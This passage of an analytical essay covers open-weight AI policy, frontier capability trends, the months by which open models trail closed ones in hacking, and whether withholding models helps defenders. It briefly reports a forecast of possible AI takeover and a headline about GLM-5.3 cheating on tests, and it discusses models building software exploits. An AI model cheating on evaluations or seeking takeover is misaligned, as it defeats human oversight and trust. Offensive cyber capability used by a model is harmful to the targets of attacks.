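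A person can consistently support both letters, since one concerns who gets access to models and the other how fast companies build them. If the leading companies slow down and open-weight models stay the same amount of time behind, open-weight models will also take longer to become dangerous. Once downloadable models can do AI research themselves, however, anyone with enough computing power could continue developing AI while the leading companies waited, so an agreement on pace would have to cover open-weight models or the computers that run them.

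OpenAI was not an initial signer of the open-weights letter but signed within days. It did not sign "Pacing the Frontier" as a company, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did. Altman told reporters in Washington that the employees' petition was "very important" and that OpenAI had helped draft its language, according to notes that thezvi reproduces. In the same conversation, he called open source an important part of the ecosystem and said he wouldn't use the word "deceleration" for what he wanted.

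An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that nobody can consistently expect artificial general intelligence and favour open source. thezvi considers this an overstatement, because a person can support open release up to some level of capability. OpenAI appears to hold roughly this view, since it published gpt-oss after testing it and keeps its best models closed. But neither letter specifies a limit, so OpenAI could support both letters without committing to a particular limit.

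Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier" but not the open-weights letter, and published his own reply instead. His policies are more obviously consistent with his forecast than OpenAI's are with its own. Because both also suit Anthropic's business, critics say commercial interest is a simpler explanation for what he and everyone else said that July.

### Commercial interests

Forlini doubts the sincerity of almost everyone who spoke against a ban on Chinese models, because they all had a business interest in preventing one. Lambert calls the main mechanism "commoditizing their complements". Complements are products that people use together, such as printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people can spend more on the other.

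Suppose, with invented prices, that each unit of AI work costs $7 for the model and $3 for computing. A customer with $10 buys one unit, and the companies that supply chips and servers receive $3. If a free model replaces the paid one, the same $10 buys about 3.3 units, and those suppliers receive all of it. Real customers might spend less in total once AI got cheaper, but the suppliers would still have good reason to favour free models.

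Nvidia is the clearest example of a company that could gain from open models. Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its big customers, are trying to depend less on its chips, while companies that run open models could become its main buyers over time. But Nvidia also gains from closed models. It invested $5 billion in Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, and has discussed guaranteeing up to $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre, according to thezvi. Other chip makers, including AMD and Intel, also signed the letter.

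Huang may sincerely believe that open models improve security, but Nvidia's signature is weak evidence that he does. If Nvidia were 95% likely to sign when he believed this and 90% likely when he didn't, the signature would raise a 50% probability that he believed it to only about 51%.

Cloud companies have more mixed interests. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell the computing power that open models need, and can host an open model without paying its developer. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. Google also sells its own closed models. All three signed, which suggests that they either expect to gain more from hosting open models than they would lose on their investments, or thought signing would do them very little harm.

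Companies that build products on other people's models have a more direct reason to sign the letter. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to Uren. DoorDash, which routes some internal tasks through Kimi, signed it. Replit also signed, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

Open-weight developers would benefit from light rules and from the public money that the letter requests. According to Lambert, a representative of the American company Reflection AI argued at a June meeting with officials for exempting open models from the testing framework on the basis of their capabilities. Reflection hadn't published a model at the time. Such an exemption is reasonable if a model is weak, but it would also have spared a company that still had to catch up. Chinese developers gain users and influence from open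 release, and American competitors such as Reflection gain from rules that apply only to Chinese models.

Closed laboratories would be the most obvious beneficiaries of limits on open weights. Kahn reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Lambert makes the same accusation about Anthropic's proposals on distillation. He thinks they would effectively ban nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States, because products built on those models depend on the models continuing to improve. Anthropic would then face much less price competition.

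Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Amodei acknowledged a ban would protect companies like his, but said this had "never been my goal". Two of his three proposals, chip controls and action against distillation, would mostly hurt Anthropic's competitors, so his support for them is about as weak as evidence as Nvidia's signature. The third, mandatory testing, would also burden Anthropic. Large companies usually cope with such costs more easily than small ones, but Kahn reports that Amodei wrote on X that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to cutting-edge models.

 

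OpenAI and Anthropic both earn most of their money by selling access to closed models, yet OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and Anthropic refused. Their business model alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI gained goodwill by signing and gave up nothing, while Anthropic faced weeks of criticism for refusing. This is some evidence that Amodei means what he says about the risks, although a reputation for caution is also part of what Anthropic sells.

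## How fast the most capable models are improving

Two public measures, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons, track improvement in the most capable models fairly directly. Both were still rising quickly in the first half of 2026. People disagree about whether progress is speeding up because AI now does more of the research, and about how well test results predict performance in real work.

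### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI puts models on one scale even though few of them have been tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI uses at least four benchmark scores for each model, from more than three dozen benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from models tested on several benchmarks, as Globaia explains, and then gives each model the score that best fits its results. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new models.

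Between September 2024 and June 2026, the best score rose from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini to 162 for Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to the record-setting models of this period rises 14 points a year. All of them are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this training had gained 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. The two analyses cover different periods and sort the models differently, but in both the rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024.

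The scores are too uncertain to tell from a few months of data whether the pace has changed again. Fable 5's 90% interval is 159 to 166, and the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, the previous record holder, is 159 to 165. If the linear trend continues, the frontier will be at about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next model to set a record.

Steady growth in the ECI also doesn't mean that models become more useful by the same amount each year. When Epoch AI tests for acceleration, it takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons, because this turns their exponential growth into a nearly straight line. The same progress can therefore look linear on the ECI and exponential when measured in time horizons. Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress is hard to test unless he specifies a scale.

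### METR's time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR has experts do a set of tasks and times them. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

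Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a value chosen for simplicity, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long as h. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of four hours. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a person, and the model itself may finish much faster.

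*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

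METR is now running out of tasks difficult enough to test the most capable models. Its original tasks would take a person between one second and 16 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, a few extra failures can move the estimate by many hours. METR warns in its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours. The true figure may be far higher, and the chart can't show whether progress has sped up since.

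The tasks also come only from software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, because AI's abilities differ greatly between types of task, but much of the data for those areas was less reliable. This limitation matters less for judging the risks of open weights than for judging economic effects, since hacking is a software task.

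### The dispute over recursive self-improvement

People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may agree on the facts but define the term differently. METR (2026) found that some writers use it for any feedback from better models to faster research, some only for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and others only for growth that needs no human involvement. Under the first definition, it began long ago. Anthropic uses the last and strictest definition, and wrote in June that AI had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

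AI companies' own figures show models doing much more of the work. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, since a model can write a great deal of code for experiments that turn out to be useless. A more relevant test compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions. Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

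In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is the best evidence that AI's help speeds up progress. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But outsiders can't check the result, because METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. In September, Anthropic itself had found no sustained doubling of its pace, although Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that the company has acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

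Epoch AI's public scores provide a partial check. Anthropic's models gained about 11 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, then about 23 points a year between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, which is consistent with a doubling. If the second period ends instead with Opus 5, which came out in July and scored slightly lower than Fable 5, the rate falls to about 18 points a year. The frontier as a whole continued to gain 14 points a year, because Anthropic spent much of this time catching up with OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have come from catching up, which is usually easier than leading.

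Even a real doubling might not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists that includes METR staff, define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up even if companies add no more researchers or computing power. In their model, the feedback loop runs through better algorithms, and it sustains an acceleration if

return to research × research gain from better AI × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

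The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and inputs to triple every year, so the return is about 1. They put the capability gain at 6.5 because a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The research gain must then be at least 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

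Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be strengthening. At OpenAI, for example, the share of research compute used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

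A gain of 9% gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, which is below the threshold. Even so, if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power keep growing as before, the equations imply that algorithms will eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop (1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3). METR's finding at Anthropic is therefore compatible with an acceleration that cannot sustain itself.

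The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that they improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs only triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. They also cite a lower estimate of 2.5 times a year, which raises the threshold to about 18%. The METR researchers among them write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

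The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply less than twice as strong. Naam argues that every step of AI research has diminishing returns, so each further speed-up requires far more computing power and money. Noahpinion describes a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has become more expensive.

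Running more copies of a model may not solve this. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra agents get through many problems faster but add much less to the range of problems they can solve. Lambert has similar doubts about using hundreds of agents, but Naam bases the argument on experiments. OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, counts against this view, since many people credit it to a large group of agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is much like mathematics and rewards the same persistence. But testing an idea for a better model can require a lot of computing power, whereas a proof only has to be checked.

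An acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. Progress could be fast in software, games and mathematics but slower in messier work. They also expect growth spurts that end when one part of the process reaches its limit. For instance, if the code that runs a model's calculations is 50% efficient, AI can make it at most twice as fast. But hacking skill could rise quickly even in a narrow acceleration, so slow progress elsewhere would do little to protect defenders.

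### Dated forecasts and what they predict

METR's findings at Anthropic led many forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi covers several of their updates and warns that people who give dates often mean different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, a safety researcher (after METR's report) | Potential takeover by AI systems | On pace for within 6–12 months |
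| AI Futures Project (after METR's report, by thezvi's account) | AI that can fully automate AI research | More likely than not in 2027 |
| thezvi (after METR's report) | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic (May 2026) | AI that could build its own successor without help | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's 2025 forecasting panel | Effective compute growing three times as fast | By 2029: 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
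| American national security practitioners (2026 survey) | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median 2032 |

METR's panel made forecasts about effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The panel's forecasts and Clark's can both be right, though the panel seems far more cautious. An AI system might be able to build its successor but have to wait months for the chips, in which case effective compute wouldn't grow three times as fast. Clark's forecast is also about what AI could do, and a company might choose not to let an AI system build its successor. The panel made its forecasts before most of the evidence from 2026 existed.

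A calculation with METR's figures shows how much the choice of event can matter. The table assumes that the most capable models had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026. It shows when that horizon would reach a month of skilled work (about 167 hours) and a year (about 2,000 hours), using METR's longer and shorter estimates of the doubling time.

| Doubling time | One month of work | One year of work |
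|---|---|---|
| 7 months | spring 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 89 days | early 2027 | end of 2027 |

At the slower pace, two people who agree about everything else can give dates two years apart because one means a month of work and the other means a year. At the faster pace, the gap is less than a year. Anyone who requires 80% success instead of 50%, or success outside software, will give a later date still.

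Different definitions explain only part of the spread in forecasts. AI Futures and thezvi disagree about when the same event will happen, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to very different dates. Some forecasts are also conditional. thezvi would be surprised if nothing close to an automated AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down. If companies or governments did slow it, a later date wouldn't show that he had misjudged the technology.

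### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have erred in both directions. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated benchmark scores, and Naam concedes that forecasters have "repeatedly underestimated AI progress" and that he may be doing the same. Extending the trend would also have produced too low an estimate. METR's original paper gave OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a time horizon of about 110 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, the frontier would have reached about six hours a year later, but Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

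AI progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, at roughly 65 to 75% of the scenario's pace according to gradings of its early predictions. At 70%, an event two years into the scenario would take almost three years to arrive. The delay could grow if the scenario's later speed-up from AI automating research turns out weaker than predicted, or shrink if METR is right about what is happening at Anthropic. *AI 2027* was still much more accurate over its first year or so than a forecast of little progress would have been.

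The experts' forecasting record is a reason to distrust long timelines that assume models will improve slowly on benchmarks. It is a weaker objection to the view, held by Narayanan and Kapoor among others, that models will do well on tests but change the economy slowly.

### Test scores and real work

Naam's later essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict, and the gap widened every month. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks, which need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong and so favour tidy problems over the unclear goals and changing requirements of ordinary work. He says METR recognises the problem and is working on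 better benchmarks.

Four months at one company is a short record, and the tasks may have changed over that time. If staff hand harder work to better models, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His results and METR's could both be correct, since METR measured well-specified tasks.

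Evidence from other businesses better fits Naam's view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The result is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption, and it may also mean the models are less useful than their scores suggest.

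Neither the executives' answers nor OpenAI's internal data are evidence of a plateau. Naam himself expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". The gap between tests and ordinary work is less reassuring about misuse than about jobs. An office assistant that fails half the time may not be worth using, but an attacker who can try a hundred targets needs only a few successes.

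## How far open-weight models trail the best closed models

How soon that attacker can download a frontier-level model depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Published estimates range from 3 to 18 months. People measure the lag on different tests and from different starting points.

### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually estimate the lag by counting the months between the release of a new open-weight model and that of the earliest closed model that did equally well on the same tests. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, for example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, has about 152 points. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro has 153 and came out in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Three days after Moonshot's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which has 159. This widened the distance to the frontier from 6 points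 to 8, but it didn't change Kimi K2.6's lag in months.

A single comparison like this is weak evidence because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6's range is 148 to 159 and Gemini 3 Pro's is 151 to 161, so the two may be equally good. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months across the leading models since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months.

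A backward-looking lag covers only the capabilities that open models have already matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, the level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag didn't show how long open models would take to gain the other nine points. In August, according to SemiAnalysis, Artificial Analysis also gave GLM-5.3 a score of 60. If the index hadn't changed in between, open models gained those nine points in about two months.

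The measured gap also depends on the test. Open models can look better on well-known benchmarks than in new situations if their developers train them on similar problems. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by about seven months on a test about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, which few developers are likely to have trained for.

### The lag in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking, the skill where it matters most for misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and puts the lag at 4 to 7 months.

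AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. Eighteen tasks suited a technically trained person with little security experience, and eight normally required more than ten years in the field. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Import AI (2026) describes V4-Pro's result as slightly weaker, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was more than eight months older.

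The models also attempted a complete attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out. V4-Pro therefore trails by more than AISI's headline range on long attacks.

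AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The simulations also contain no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI may have slightly overstated the open models' lag, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

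The lag in hacking seems to have shrunk. AISI put it at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of 4 to 8 months in general ability, using other organisations' data. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability grew from 3 months to 4 over roughly the same period. Open models may be catching up in hacking while falling slightly further behind in general ability. Their developers have put a lot of effort into coding, which hacking depends on.

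### How close Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came

AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict when open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Two stronger Chinese models appeared within weeks.

Moonshot opened paid access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 "genuinely capable of many of the same coding and agentic tasks" that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. This is evidence that Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models in everyday programming, but it doesn't measure hacking ability. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 once the weights were out. GLM-5.3 has since taken first place among open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index, and Z.ai claims in its model card, *GLM-5.3*,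 that the model also ranks first among them in coding.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and compared it with Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports the company's own tests, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on finding and confirming software flaws and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was much worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures this, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a separate six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

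In Anthropic's tests on its version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference could easily be chance. The success rates, 12% and 14%, are far below Z.ai's percentages, so the companies evidently scored the benchmark differently. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Lambert also says that GLM-5.3 crossed this threshold.

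Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it supports the company's case for mandatory testing, and Z.ai has an interest in looking strong. Independent evidence is less clear. CAISI found in September that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking, but that doesn't establish whether it equals Mythos Preview. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at some multistage attacks.

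Epoch AI's hacking index, however, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore match Mythos Preview at one difficult kind of attack but trail it across a wider range of hacking tasks.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Lambert expected a longer lag than Epoch AI or AISI measured. He told Turing Post that the best open models would probably stay 6 to 9 months behind, and in April 2026 he gave a wider range of 6 to 18 months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so the first estimate would put an open equivalent between October 2026 and January 2027, and the second would extend that to October 2027.

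| Estimate | Lag | Open equivalent due |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability (October 2025) | 3 months | July 2026 |
| Edwards and Emberson, general ability (May 2026) | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI, hacking (July 2026) | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Lambert, in Turing Post | 6–9 months | October 2026 to January 2027 |
| Lambert, in Interconnects (April 2026) | 6–18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 |

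Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That puts the weights' release at about 28 August, 4.7 months after Anthropic's announcement. If GLM-5.3 counts as Mythos-level, AISI's range was right, Edwards and Emberson's average was close, and both of Lambert's estimates were too long.

But Lambert counts his 6 to 18 months from when a capability is "available within a closed lab", as he put it in Interconnects, while Epoch AI and AISI count from a model's release. His range was right too if Anthropic's staff had a model as capable as Mythos Preview by 28 February, six months before 28 August. If they had it two months before the announcement, for instance, the lag was 6.7 months. An estimate of four months would look much too short by that measure, but it would be unfair to judge Epoch AI that way,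 since it never claimed to measure from internal use.

The end date is also open to dispute. If catching up means matching Mythos Preview across Epoch AI's whole hacking index, then arguably no open model had done so by mid-October, more than six months after the announcement. By that standard, Lambert's range looks right from either starting date.

### What could narrow or widen the lag

Distillation can narrow the lag. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. Lambert thinks distillation helps open models keep up on benchmarks, though it may not help much.

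Distillation also requires access to the closed model's outputs, and Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 did match it within five months, the restriction didn't delay Z.ai much, although Z.ai could have distilled other closed models that anyone can pay to use.

A shortage of chips widens the lag. Lambert told Turing Post that Chinese laboratories have people as talented as those at OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less computing power and less money to buy data. The Allen Institute for AI, where he worked at the time, spent millions of dollars on synthetic training data for its Olmo 3 model. He estimated that frontier companies spend closer to billions on comparable computing, so he saw no reason to expect open models to catch up. But chip controls may become less effective over time. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk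 stance* cites critics who say the controls mainly help China's own chip industry grow.

In April, Lambert predicted that the best open models would soon fall further behind in overall ability. By August, he had admitted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* to some "denial" about how well Chinese labs were keeping up.

One explanation is that developers don't have to pay to train every new model from scratch. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits every improvement to post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model on tasks such as writing and fixing code. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai writes that this ability developed "faster than we expected" as the company increased post-training, so a developer may bring a model's ability to a dangerous level without intending to. The lag could still widen if the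 next advance requires a much larger base model, which would cost far more to train.

Release decisions could change the lag more suddenly. Alibaba already offers some of its Qwen models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through a paid interface. If Z.ai and Moonshot also stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow by a month every month until someone released a better open model.

Chinese companies have a commercial reason to keep releasing open weights, which help them win foreign customers. But Lambert doesn't think they have worked out how to make money from these releases, which could eventually lead them to stop.

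Closed companies can also shorten the measured lag by releasing their models later. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open equivalent appears four months after the release, the measured lag is four months but the actual lag is seven. Epoch AI has warned that companies keep their most advanced models out of public comparisons, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) mentions one such model, OpenAI's IM1, which existed only inside the company and was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack. If models like this speed up their owners' research, open developers may fall further behind, since they get similar help only later.

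### What a Mythos-scale model costs to run

For his estimate of $10,000 a day, Lambert assumed that Mythos Preview has about 8 trillion parameters, roughly twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6, and needs about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, which works out at about $4 per chip per hour. He inferred the size partly from Anthropic's prices, which were five times higher for Mythos Preview than for Opus, and he warns readers not to treat his figures as fact.

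Open models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 chips, according to Commey. Few small companies and hardly any individuals have that many.

But an attacker doesn't have to rent a cluster by the day, because hosting companies run open models and charge by the amount of text processed. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one full attempt at its simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $10,000, someone could make more than 200 attempts with GLM-5.2. In an Anthropic experiment that Kumari describes, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40 and 20 minutes of a person's time.

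The daily cost of running a very large model mostly limits who can do so privately. A hosting company can watch for misuse and ban customers, so a careful criminal has a reason to rent or buy hardware instead, and organised groups can afford to.

This barrier should also fall. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier models within a year or less. If the pattern continues, a home computer could run something comparable to Mythos Preview by April 2027. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should prepare for this by improving security.

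### What withholding a model buys

A temporary delay can still be useful if it helps defenders more than attackers. Commey built a mathematical model to work out when it does.

Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a closed model or find a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is free and easy. Defenders include many small organisations without good alternatives. When a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute after a random wait, and each group's chance of finding one stays constant over time. In the baseline, the wait averages 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders, values Commey chose for illustration.

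Under these assumptions, withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. Publishing the weights helps a group only if it would otherwise still be waiting. The expected gain t years later is

usefulness × e^(−t / average wait)

After one year, there is a 39% chance that sophisticated attackers would still be waiting and a 50% chance that defenders would be. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it adds more to the defenders' expected capability. But opportunistic attackers would almost certainly still be waiting, so they would get nearly the full benefit of publication. The case for withholding the model therefore depends heavily on how much harm opportunistic attackers would do.

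Commey compares four policies: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it immediately with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. The safeguards deter only some of the opportunistic attackers. With the baseline values, the best policy is to give defenders 1.72 years with the model and then publish it with safeguards. Publishing it immediately with safeguards is a close second. Commey cautions against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is near the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. That delay is also longer than Lambert's upper estimate of the lag, so another developer would probably publish an equivalent model first.

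Early access gives defenders a head start only if they put protection in place before the period ends and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute. The chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the period in years, λ is 1 divided by the attackers' average wait, and μ is 1 divided by the average time defenders need. Commey's baseline assumes that defenders need 4.8 months on average. The chance is about 54% for a period of 4.7 months, which is the time between Mythos Preview's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. It is about 32% for two months. Even with unlimited time it is only 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

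Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Each vulnerability remains dangerous until someone writes a patch and users install it. Organisations outside the programme had no comparable head start, because they and attackers got access to GLM-5.3's weights on the same day.

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, keeping control in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on how widely the inputs vary. Keeping control was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where publishing with safeguards was best in 33.4%.

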